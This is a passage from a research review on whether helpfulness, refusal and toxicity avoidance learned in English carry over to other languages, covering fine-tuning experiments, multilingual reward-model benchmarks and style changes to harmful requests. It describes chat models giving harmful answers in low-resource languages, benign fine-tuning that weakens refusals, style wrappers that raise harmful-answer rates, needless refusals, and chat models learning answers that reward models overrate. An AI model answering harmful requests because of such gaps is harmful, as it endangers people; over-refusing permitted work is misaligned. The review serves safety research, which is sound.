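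Yang and colleagues then used the English preferences to produce training data for other languages, with the DPO-tuned model serving as its own reward model. For each prompt in, say, Spanish, they sampled ten answers and scored each as a reply to the English version of the prompt, with an added request to answer in Spanish. The best and worst answers became a new preference pair. These pairs agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 61% to 69% of the time in the four languages. Agreement was only 54% to 57% when they scored the answers against the prompt in the same language, and no better than chance when they translated the answers into English first.

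Two rounds of this training also helped in languages with less text. The win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili, compared with a rise from 17.4% to 32.1% in English. These rates are not corrected for length. The training included prompts in all four languages, and only the judgement of which answer is better carried over from English.

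There is more evidence that online training transfers well across languages, though it comes from reasoning problems. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning generalized across languages better than SFT. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on puzzles whose answers a program can check. Training on English puzzles raised scores by 25.9 points in English and 17.3 in Swahili, a transfer ratio of 0.67. Training on Swahili puzzles raised the Swahili score much more, by 32.2 points. A few combinations of model and training language caused large losses on other tasks in other languages, even where most scores improved.

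### How well current models follow instructions in other languages

In the strongest models, instruction following now drops only modestly outside English. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same 321 prompts in English and 14 Indian languages. Each prompt contained conditions that a program can check, such as a number of paragraphs or a required word. The table shows the share of prompts on which a model met every condition.

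| Model | English | Average of 14 Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6% | 38.2% |

Some of the loss comes from difficulty understanding the instruction rather than writing the answer. When a Hindi prompt asked for an answer in English, models did 28 points worse on average than with the same request in English, the largest gap for any kind of condition in Hindi. The gap between open and closed models also appears when models operate websites. *LoWAgent* (2026), which tests this in several low-resource languages, found the steepest losses in open models.

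All these tests compare finished models, so they can't show how much English fine-tuning contributed to the results. But they do show that helpfulness can drop as well as refusal. Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusals nearly disappeared in Somali, also had its score for following harmless instructions fall by more than half, although in different languages.

Among the models that Aziz and colleagues tested for refusal, Gemma 2 9B kept far more of its refusals in low-resource languages than Qwen2.5 7B did. Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested the same two models in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, a benchmark of instruction following in 30 languages. Gemma and Qwen scored about the same in English (74.4% and 73.7%), but Gemma scored higher in Swahili (62.5% and 32.9%) and Yoruba (30.1% and 19.8%). So the model that kept more of its refusals also kept more of its ability to follow instructions. Two models can't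 establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if both behaviours depend on how well a model knows the language.

The Yoruba scores may be too low if they share a flaw that Zeng and colleagues found in translated tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 7 points lower in Yoruba with plain machine translations than with prompts adapted to the language.

### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

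Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can change how it responds to harmful requests. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 English instructions with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each on one language at a time. They averaged each result over three training runs.

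They then gave every model 440 harmful requests in English. Models tuned in another language also received the same requests in that language, and native speakers had checked the translations. The table shows how often the smallest model in each family gave harmful responses before and after one pass through the training data.

| Model | Tuning language | Tested in English | Tested in the tuning language |
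|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% to 65.5% | as left |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% to 72.0% | 17.7% to 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% to 76.8% | 16.6% to 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% to 38.4% | as left |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% to 49.5% | 13.2% to 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% to 50.5% | 23.0% to 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% to 69.8% | as left |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% to 72.5% | 65.7% to 43.0% |
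| | Hindi | 83.2% to 36.5% | 42.3% to 4.8% |

Fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on a thousand harmless examples in Portuguese raised its harmful-response rate by 43 percentage points in Portuguese and 42 in English. In Llama 3.2 1B, tuning in English raised the English rate by just 4 points, while tuning in Portuguese or Hindi raised it about four times as much.

The larger models changed less, and in different ways. Gemma 3 4B had the largest relative increase, giving harmful answers to four times as many Portuguese requests after tuning in Portuguese as before. English tuning hardly affected it, and tuning in other languages mostly lowered its harmful-response rate in English. Llama 3.2 3B answered more harmful requests in English whatever the tuning language, but its harmful-response rate in the tuning language itself rose in only about half the cases.

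The drop in Qwen3 0.6B probably reflects damage to the model, because it also answered fewer harmless requests after tuning. The Irish results are also hard to interpret, because reviewers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

The rise in harmful responses in the tuning language may partly reflect better comprehension instead of weaker refusal. Most models started with lower harmful-response rates in that language than in English, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that tuning may have improved their grasp of it. Low starting rates also inflate ratios such as "fourfold". The models already handled English well, so the English results are better evidence that tuning in one language can weaken refusals in another.

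The size of the effect depends on the training settings. With gentler updates, the harmful-response rate of Gemma 3 1B in English rose to between 36.8% and 44.8%, instead of between 65.5% and 76.8%. Hawkins and colleagues also ran a smaller check on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, using the gentler setting and only English and Hindi data. Llama 3.1 8B again gave more harmful answers in English, while the Qwen models gave fewer. This time, Llama's increase was larger after English tuning than after Hindi tuning. These results do not show what happens in the much larger models that most people use. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs*, had already found that fine-tuning that makes a model less safe in one language can also make it less safe in others.

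### Whether willingness to comply is what spreads

The training examples in this experiment were all harmless requests followed by answers. A model could learn from them to be helpful in Portuguese, or it could learn more broadly to answer whatever anyone asks. Learning to answer everything would, in every language, improve its score on ordinary requests and weaken its refusals. The spread of helpfulness and the loss of harmlessness would then be the same effect measured on two kinds of request.

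The results for Gemma 3 1B fit this idea, but those for Llama 3.2 1B fit it less well. If Llama had simply learned to comply, English examples should have weakened its English refusals at least as much as Portuguese examples did, but they weakened them far less. The tuning may instead have disturbed whatever makes the model refuse, without teaching it to comply. If languages share the internal signals behind refusal, disturbing those signals in one language would affect the others. The amount of change alone can't explain the results, because in five of the six models Hawkins and colleagues measured larger shifts in internal signals after English tuning than after tuning in any other language.

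Tests with harmless requests should help to separate these explanations, but the available ones are inconclusive. In Gemma 3 1B, the rate of answers to harmless requests barely changed while harmful answers rose sharply. The tuning may have affected only refusals, or the model may already have been answering nearly every harmless request, leaving the rate little room to rise. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be more informative, since chat models often refuse them. If the model had become more willing in general, it should answer more of these too.

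A chat model could fail to refuse harmful requests in Hausa for two reasons, which matters for the usual claim that fine-tuning carries helpfulness further than harmlessness. Its refusal training may never have carried over to Hausa, or it may have carried over before the much larger amount of helpfulness data undid it. The finished model's harmful-response rate is the same in both cases, so only training on each kind of data separately would tell them apart.

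## English-only training for refusal, tested in other languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained a model only to refuse, and only in English, then tested it in English and eleven other European languages. This shows how far refusal spreads when no helpfulness data can undo it. Refusal carried over to the other eleven languages far better than in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

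### Four language mixes

The training data came from RefusEU, a dataset Krasnodębska and colleagues built for the purpose. Language models wrote its harmful requests in each language, covering 14 kinds of harm such as fraud and hate. Each request has two answers, one that refuses and one that mostly complies, and the refusal is always preferred.

Krasnodębska and colleagues started from two of Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which other developers had modified to remove their refusals. They trained both with DPO on four mixes of languages and tested them on 1,400 new harmful requests per language. Two safety classifiers labelled the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed.

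The table shows harmful-response rates in percent. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, though even these have far more text than Hausa or Igbo.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B: English | 8B: six lower-resource | 8B: all twelve | 70B: English | 70B: six lower-resource | 70B: all twelve |
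|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original chat model | – | 0.60 | 18.49 | 10.25 | 3.29 | 4.42 | 3.01 |
| None, refusals removed | – | 74.71 | 58.99 | 59.38 | 81.14 | 68.69 | 67.93 |
| English only | 2,889 | 0.94 | 3.29 | 2.52 | 0.05 | 9.06 | 5.12 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 0.57 | 3.85 | 3.20 | 0.43 | 5.18 | 2.89 |
| All but English | 31,779 | 2.50 | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.86 | 2.01 |
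| All twelve, balanced | 34,668 | 1.21 | 5.98 | 3.52 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

English-only training removed nearly all harmful answers in English. In the lower-resource languages, it removed 87% of them at 70B and 94% at 8B. The transfer ratios are 0.74 and 0.76. Because these languages started with fewer harmful answers than English, removing all of them would have raised the ratios to only 0.85 and 0.80.

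These ratios are about as high as the 0.77 for helpfulness after English DPO on Llama 3 8B, though that figure came from a different model and test. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't train a matching model on English helpfulness data, so their experiment can't show whether refusal or helpfulness would have transferred better to other languages.

### Whether English is enough

RefusEU concludes that training only in English is not enough to ensure safety in other languages. After English-only training, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.80% of requests in Slovenian and 13.54% in Slovak, compared with 1.47% and 0.71% after training on the balanced mix. In the lower-resource languages, the English-only model was also less safe than Meta's original.

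At 8B, by contrast, training on English alone left fewer harmful answers than the balanced mix (2.52% against 3.52%). The balanced mix did worst of the four at 8B in the figures Krasnodębska and colleagues report, although they write that it did best at both sizes.

The balanced mix also has twelve times as many pairs as the English one, so part of its advantage at 70B may come from more training. A run on 34,668 English pairs would have tested this. The mix without English includes as much Polish as the balanced mix, yet 8.25% of the 70B model's Polish answers were harmful after training on it, compared with 0.55% after training on the balanced mix. English refusals may be unusually useful for Polish, or the results may vary a good deal from one training run to the next. The paper reports no repeated runs that could distinguish between these explanations.

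Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, using 2,889 pairs each time. Training on English transferred best, leaving an average of 2.7% harmful answers in the other eleven languages. The average was 3.7% after training on French, 6.2% after German, 16.0% after Lithuanian and 22.0% after Latvian. Even training on Latvian cut harmful answers in English from 74.71% to 35.00%.

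In seven of the eleven other languages, English examples worked better than examples in the language itself. Latvian requests got harmful answers 6.16% of the time after English training and 8.07% after Latvian training. The English data may have been cleaner. When a researcher checked 100 pairs per language, the rejected answer was dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones. But French also had only 63 dangerous rejected answers, and training on French still transferred second best.

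### Answers in the wrong language

A low harmful-response rate at 8B doesn't necessarily mean the model refused properly. After English-only training, the 8B model replied in the language of the request only about half the time in the lower-resource languages, while the 70B model nearly always did. The table shows results for Slovak after training the 8B model on each high-resource language.

| Training language | Answers in Slovak | Harmful answers to Slovak requests |
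|---|---|---|
| French | 7.6% | 1.87% |
| German | 10.0% | 4.40% |
| English | 23.4% | 3.63% |
| Spanish | 31.2% | 8.36% |
| Portuguese | 70.7% | 23.71% |
| Italian | 78.6% | 25.32% |

The models that kept answering in Slovak gave harmful answers far more often, possibly because a model that switches to a language such as English can use refusals it learned well in that language. This could also explain why English-only training seemed to work better at 8B than at 70B, where the model answered in Slovak and gave more harmful answers. The models trained on Lithuanian and Latvian were exceptions, as they rarely answered in Slovak but still gave harmful answers to 12.32% and 18.39% of Slovak requests, respectively.

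A refusal in English is still safe, although it may be of little use to someone who reads only Slovak. A larger concern is that the model may have lost some of its ability to answer at all. After English-only training, the average score on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in many languages, barely changed, going from 52.35 to 52.36 at 8B and from 72.97 to 72.88 at 70B. However, a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model can write in Slovak.

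A language model graded answers to short harmless tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, for correctness from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, English-only training lowered the average score from 2.05 to 1.14 for the 8B model and from 4.15 to 3.48 for the 70B model. If these figures are right, harmlessness spread to the lower-resource languages while helpfulness there fell. But they may contain errors, because the 8B model's published fluency and correctness scores before training are identical to two decimals in all six lower-resource languages, which looks like a copying mistake.

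Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't test for needless refusals, and their training data contained no harmless requests. At 70B, the correctness scores are too high for a model that refuses everything. At 8B, the scores don't show whether the model refused harmless tasks, answered in the wrong language or wrote nonsense. Needless refusals can rise even when the training data includes harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports a slight rise in one open model, Apertus, and a substantial one in Olmo.

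### Whether the training taught refusal or restored it

Meta's chat models had learned to refuse in several languages before other developers removed that behaviour. Much of what the models had learned about harmful requests may have survived the removal. A few thousand English examples could have reactivated refusal in every language, which would be easier than teaching refusal for the first time.

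Meta's report on these models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives some reason to think so. Its safety results cover eight supported languages: the six high-resource languages in RefusEU, plus Hindi and Thai. Meta found that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer to other languages" and concluded that each language needed its own safety data, though some languages benefited from transfer and others needed more data of their own. This earlier multilingual training may explain why English refusals spread so easily in RefusEU after spreading poorly at Meta.

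Restoration explains the results in high-resource languages best. The lower-resource languages are not among the eight languages, yet the original 70B chat model gave harmful answers to only 4.42% of requests in them. Refusal had apparently spread to them during Meta's own training. English-only DPO restored most but not all of that refusal, leaving the rate of harmful answers at 9.06%.

Restoration can't fully explain the results at 8B, because restoring a behaviour shouldn't make it stronger than it was. The original chat model gave harmful answers to 18.49% of requests in the lower-resource languages, and the retrained model to 3.29%. In Latvian, the rates were 34.55% and 6.16%. The extra safety may come from new learning, helped by training requests that closely resembled the test requests, or from the language switching and poor answers described above.

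A base model that had never learned to refuse would give a cleaner test. *How I Aligned Your Model* applied the same safety data to base and chat models, and reports that languages left out of training gained nearly as much as those included. But the training covered several languages, so the result doesn't show what training on English alone would do.

### Toxic text in seventeen languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) avoid most of this problem in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, which studies a different kind of harm. They used DPO to train models, mostly base models, to avoid toxic text such as insults, threats and obscenities. The training data consisted of 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one.

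They then gave each model about 1,000 prompts per language that tend to provoke toxic text, and had it continue each prompt 25 times for 20 tokens (roughly a dozen words). An automatic scorer called Perspective rated the continuations for toxicity. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over 17 languages including English.

| Model | Before | After English DPO |
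|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in them. The smaller BLOOM model also remained more toxic when the researchers trained it this way than when they trained all its weights.

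The models' other abilities changed less. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three multiple-choice tests moved by less than one point in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. But the continuations became somewhat less fluent in all six models, as measured by how well another language model could predict them.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, used the same English data on newer chat models and found larger side effects. DPO again reduced toxicity in English and in other languages, but Llama 3.1 8B more often continued in the wrong language, and two Aya models became less fluent. For one German prompt, Llama's continuation changed from toxic German to non-toxic text in another language. Such switching does not explain the measured fall in toxicity, because they scored only the continuations that stayed in the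 language of the prompt. SFT on the preferred continuations made the models more toxic, so the transfer depends on the training method as well as the data.

### How English training reaches other languages

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in mGPT's neurons. A neuron in this kind of model responds to certain patterns in the text so far, and a strong response makes certain next words more likely. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to separate toxic English comments from harmless ones. Then they picked the 100 neurons whose output was most similar to what the classifier had learned to detect. Thirty-six of these were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

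Many of the 36 neurons promoted related words in several languages, such as sexual terms in English, Malay, Arabic and Russian. Toxic prompts in languages other than English also activated them. When Li and colleagues manually reduced the activity of these 36 of the 196,608 neurons, the average toxicity score over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. After English DPO, the same neurons were less active in every language. On this account, English training reduces toxicity in other languages because the languages share the neurons it suppresses.

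The intervention shows that these neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but DPO may reduce toxicity mainly by other means. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in English with four other models. They copied the most toxic neurons' post-DPO activations into the pre-DPO model, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. Most of the effect came from small changes spread over a large share of the neurons. Those changes may also carry over to other languages, but the experiment didn't test that.

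If languages share internal signals, transfer should be strongest where a model represents the same sentence similarly in both languages. To measure this similarity, Li and colleagues checked whether the English sentence whose representation was closest to that of, say, a Korean prompt was its translation. Across languages, matching accuracy correlated with the fall in toxicity at 0.73 in mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 in three other models. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least pretraining text.

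The amount of pretraining text in a language may predict the fall in toxicity better than sentence similarity does. Neplenbroek and colleagues reproduced the link with sentence similarity in only some of their models. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, predicted the fall moderately well in all of them except the Aya models.

### Avoiding toxic text and refusing requests

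Avoiding toxic text is an easier task than refusing harmful requests. Almost any continuation without insults or obscenities counts as a success, even if it ignores the prompt. A model can do well by making a limited set of words less likely, and many of those words have close counterparts in other languages. To refuse correctly, a model must identify a harmful request even when it is worded politely, and still answer a harmless request about the same subject. Li and colleagues draw a similar contrast, citing earlier work, including Shen and colleagues' experiments, in which refusal transferred poorly across languages. They suggest that transfer may depend on the task.

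In RefusEU, training on English refusals did carry over to other European languages, so this contrast is not absolute. The training also reduced the share of toxic prompts in Li and colleagues' benchmark to which the 8B model gave harmful continuations, from 18.12% to 0.99% averaged over the twelve languages. Refusal may also depend on neurons that languages share. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Transfers Safety?* that suppressing a small set of neurons English shares with other languages weakened refusals in those languages.

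### Where the evidence stops

All twelve languages in RefusEU use the Latin alphabet and belong to the Indo-European family. Li and colleagues covered a wider range, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean, but no low-resource languages, because Perspective doesn't support them. Both experiments therefore leave out the languages in which chat models most often fail to refuse harmful requests.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured activity linked to refusal inside models given prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most pairings of a model and a language, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the refusal signal they produced in English. The researchers argue that the models understand the harmful ideas but fail to connect them to refusal, because the models represented literal translations and culturally adapted versions of a prompt almost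 identically. This is weak evidence of comprehension, since a model that understood neither version might also represent them alike.

Shen and colleagues found that English-only safety training hardly changed how often Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses in low-resource languages. A newer model might do better. Repeating the RefusEU experiment in languages such as Hausa and Igbo, with harmless requests added to the test, would show whether it does.

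## Reward models that judge helpful and safe answers in many languages

A chat model that answers a harmful request in Hausa may have misunderstood the request, failed to recognize the harm, or been unable to write a refusal in Hausa. Testing a reward model rules out the last explanation, because a reward model only scores finished answers. In each test, the model scores two answers to a request and succeeds if it gives the better one the higher score, so guessing succeeds half the time. Researchers can use this format to test the same model on helpfulness pairs and safety pairs, in the same languages and with the same translator. RLHF depends on the reward model's scores, and for Shen and colleagues it failed at this step in low-resource languages.

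### The drop from English

In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English benchmark of answer pairs into 23 languages with Google Translate. They removed pairs that had translated badly or made sense only in English, such as requests for rhymes. The Chat category has 296 pairs on ordinary requests, Chat-Hard has 407 whose answers are harder to tell apart, and Reasoning has 1,430 on mathematics and code. The 736 Safety pairs include harmful requests, where refusing is the better answer. They also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how best to destroy an opponent at chess, where refusing is the worse answer.

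The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the ten best models lost outside English. A negative number means a model did better in the other languages.

| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.8 | 11.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
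| Llama 3 70B | 2.4 | 9.1 | −2.9 | 2.1 |
| Command R+ | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 10.3 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 20.4 | 2.3 | 11.5 | −1.0 |
| Mean of the ten | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

(The paper prints slightly different means, which don't match its own rows.)

Helpfulness and safety fell by about the same amount on average, but the results differed by type of model. The first seven are chat models that the researchers prompted to pick the better answer. They lost 1.7 points in Chat and 4.4 in Safety, and six of the seven lost more in Safety. The last three get their scores from preference tuning. Two are separate reward models, and the third is a DPO-tuned model used as its own reward model. These three lost 17.1 points in Chat and 8.9 in Safety.

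The comparison also depends on the helpfulness test. The seven prompted models lost 6.1 points in Chat-Hard, more than in Safety. Plain Chat pairs may simply be easy for large chat models in any language.

Part of every drop comes from translation, since scores rose by 1 to 3 points when Gureja and colleagues replaced a weaker translator with Google's. The labels are also less certain in Safety than in the other categories. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish at first agreed with 80% to 87% of the benchmark's labels. In most disagreements, the annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as errors and resolved them with the annotators, after which agreement rose to between 94% and 98%.

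### Reward models trained only on English

These ten models had different training data, much of it unpublished. For *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained their own reward models from three chat models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, using English preference pairs that covered both helpfulness and safety. They tested the reward models on their own translations of the same English benchmark. The table shows the three models' average accuracy.

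| Test language | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.0% | 79.5% | 89.3% | 95.8% |
| Spanish | 83.7% | 70.3% | 89.7% | 73.1% |
| Italian | 82.9% | 70.2% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Korean | 69.6% | 62.4% | 85.9% | 72.5% |
| Chinese | 56.1% | 66.0% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Transfer ratio | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The ratios can be calculated because accuracy before training should be about 50%, since the layer that turns a model's activations into a score begins with random weights. By this measure, judgement of safety transferred almost completely, while judgement of helpfulness lost more than 40% of its gain. Safety transferred better than helpfulness in all three models, which is the reverse of the usual claim.

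Hong and colleagues also trained reward models on machine translations of the same data. The models trained on Korean picked the better Chat answer 70.3% of the time in Korean but 86.7% in English. The Korean test was harder for every model, because of the translation or because the models are weaker in Korean, so the English-trained models' low Korean score doesn't mean that what they learned in English failed to transfer. The English-trained models did at least as well in Safety as models trained in the test language in all four languages, and were clearly worse in Chat only in Chinese, by 12.7 points.

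The researchers attribute the success of English training to how little it changes the model's existing representations. Training on Korean, by contrast, made the model's representations of the same passage in different languages more alike, and may have erased finer distinctions. The starting models had already been through chat and safety training, so English examples may have drawn on their existing multilingual knowledge of refusals, as in RefusEU.

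### A second run in 2026

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, ran four prompted chat models and four reward models on M-RewardBench again. They describe the benchmark's translations as professional human work, but it uses the filtered Google translations. *mR3* (2025), which presents a newer multilingual reward model, also notes this. The next table compares the three studies by average drop from English in percentage points, with the range across models in brackets.

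| Models | Drop in Chat | Drop in Safety | Safety fell more in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gureja and colleagues, prompted | 1.7 (0.6 to 2.8) | 4.4 (−2.9 to 9.6) | 6 of 7 |
| Gureja and colleagues, preference-tuned | 17.1 (10.3 to 20.8) | 8.9 (3.4 to 11.7) | 1 of 3 |
| Hong and colleagues, trained on English | 17.9 (15.3 to 19.4) | 2.1 (0.7 to 4.0) | 0 of 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, prompted | 2.4 (1.0 to 3.2) | 2.4 (1.9 to 3.1) | 2 of 4 |
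| Zhou and colleagues, reward models | 7.5 (1.5 to 11.8) | 7.1 (6.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |

Safety fell more in 11 of the 21 comparisons and Chat in the other 10. Scores in the 2026 results are still generally lower than in English, but neither behaviour consistently falls more. Individual results also vary between studies, with BTRM Qwen 2 7B losing 10.3 points in Chat in the first study and 1.5 in the last, on what should be the same benchmark. The 2026 figures appear to come from only about 100 pairs per language and category, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

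### Low-resource languages

M-RewardBench has no languages like Hausa or Swahili. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) includes Swahili, Basque and Galician, and avoids translating whole answer pairs where possible. Its Chat pairs are real conversations in seven languages, ranked by people. GPT-4 matched the human ranking 69.1% of the time in English and 74.3% on average in the other six languages. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model in the study, the figures were 65.0% and 63.3%. Neither model did clearly worse outside English, which suggests that translation caused part of the loss in the other Chat tests, although the conversations differ between languages and each language has fewer than 100.

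For Safety, they machine-translated harmful requests and harmful answers, and had GPT-4o-mini write a refusal in each language. They report that accuracy was 18.4% lower in low-resource languages than in English. That average means little, because eight of the twelve models scored below chance on Safety overall. GPT-4o preferred the refusal only 41.3% of the time even in English. The two best reward models are more informative:

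| Safety accuracy | English | Galician | Basque | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91.3% | 86.5% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 77.5% | 43.0% | 40.9% |

Accuracy held up in Galician, which is close to Portuguese, but collapsed in Basque and Swahili. The drop is more convincing because the refusals were better written than the translated harmful answers, so a model could have scored well just by preferring fluent text.

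MM-Eval has no Chat pairs in low-resource languages to compare with this. It does have mathematics problems in Swahili, where Skywork picked the correct solution 77.7% of the time, against 72.2% in English. Son and colleagues point out that the wrong solutions, which a language model wrote, are less convincing in low-resource languages and therefore easier to reject. The Swahili score may therefore not support the usual claim that competence carries over to low-resource languages and safety does not.

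### What the models may be recognizing

High accuracy in English doesn't guarantee that a reward model has learned the right thing. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, across 69 such shifts. This is the controlled study that Anwar and colleagues cited in their survey. As a baseline, it used the rule of always picking the answer that the original language model finds more probable. The measure of generalization was

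(accuracy on the new task − baseline accuracy) / accuracy reachable by training on the new task.

On the 15 hardest shifts, LoRA training was the most accurate method on familiar inputs, at 94%, but it did not generalize best. It improved on the baseline by only 4% on new inputs, while a method that scores answers along a single direction in the model's activations reached 86% on familiar inputs and improved by 12% on new ones. One of LoRA's better results came from training on English and testing on Spanish answers, where it improved by 15%.

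Some of the apparent generalization came from shortcuts. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python code picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. But when an instruction asked for a wrong answer, the same model chose correctly in only 42% of pairs, though it could have reached 95% with training on that task. Across all the shifts, its choices matched the more probable answer 70% of the time and the right answer 66%. Clymer and colleagues conclude that such models learn to favour answers that resemble ordinary internet text, which are usually also the helpful ones.

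Reward models can also use a shortcut with refusals, which is to recognise their form. Refusals tend to be short and to open with an apology, even after clumsy translation. A good answer to an ordinary question often differs from a mediocre one in detail and style, which translation can obscure. This could explain why reward models that barely beat guessing on Chinese Chat pairs got 84% of Chinese Safety pairs right. A model that always favoured the refusal would fail on the harmless requests in the Safety category, so the shortcut can't account for a perfect score. Separate scores for the harmful and the harmless requests would be needed to tell how much it explains.

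### From ranking answers to using the scores

A reward model can rank answers correctly within each language even when its scores aren't comparable across languages. Zhou and colleagues found that the worse answer in each pair scored higher in languages with less text online. A filter that accepts everything above a fixed score would therefore accept more bad answers in those languages. One Skywork model ranked 93% of Safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but the same cut-off accepted 23% of the worse answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Adjusting the cut-off for each language reduced such gaps by 61% on average.

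In this respect, safety may suffer slightly more than helpfulness. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap in acceptance between the most and least leniently scored languages was 19.6 points in Safety and 14.0 in Chat-Hard. For Qwen3-32B, the gaps were 32.7 and 29.7 points. Son and colleagues found that good answers, by contrast, got lower scores in low-resource languages. Both findings could be explained if reward models distinguish good answers from bad ones less sharply in languages they handle less well.

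A reward model that judges answers well also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a chat model trained with it. When Hong and colleagues used their English-trained reward models to choose DPO data in other languages, the resulting chat model's win rate rose by up to 9.3 points, but they tested only instruction following. Son and colleagues had five reward models pick the best of 32 solutions to competition mathematics problems in several languages, and a model's rank on M-RewardBench barely predicted how well it picked. Clymer and colleagues warn that a chat model can learn to produce the answers its reward model overrates, so a reward model's errors can matter more in training than on a benchmark. For example, if a reward model overrates a few types of harmful answer in Swahili, training could weaken refusals in that language even if the reward model ranks most Swahili pairs correctly.

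## Changes of wording, style and text task

A request in English can still differ from the training data in wording, style or task. A model that reads English well should understand a request for a list or a poem, so poor comprehension can't easily explain a failure to refuse. Mismatched generalization could explain it if safety training left out forms that the model handles well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that refusals can fail when only the grammatical form of a request changes, and that training on examples in that form restored them.

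### Harmful requests with and without a style

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, split harmful requests into style and content. In the harmless request "create a list of healthy snacks", for example, the style is "create a list of" and the content is "healthy snacks". They used GPT-4o to extract the content of each request in seven benchmarks, using only words from the original. They then gave 32 chat models the resulting 2,134 requests, each with and without the style.

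Twenty-eight of the 32 models gave harmful answers more often when the style was present. The increase was largest in the Mistral models, followed by OLMo and Qwen, and was smaller or negative in Gemma and Llama. Neither model size nor release date predicted the increase.

However, the two versions are not quite the same request. "Healthy snacks" is only a topic, so a model can respond with harmless general information without refusing. Some of the rise may come from turning the topic into a request.

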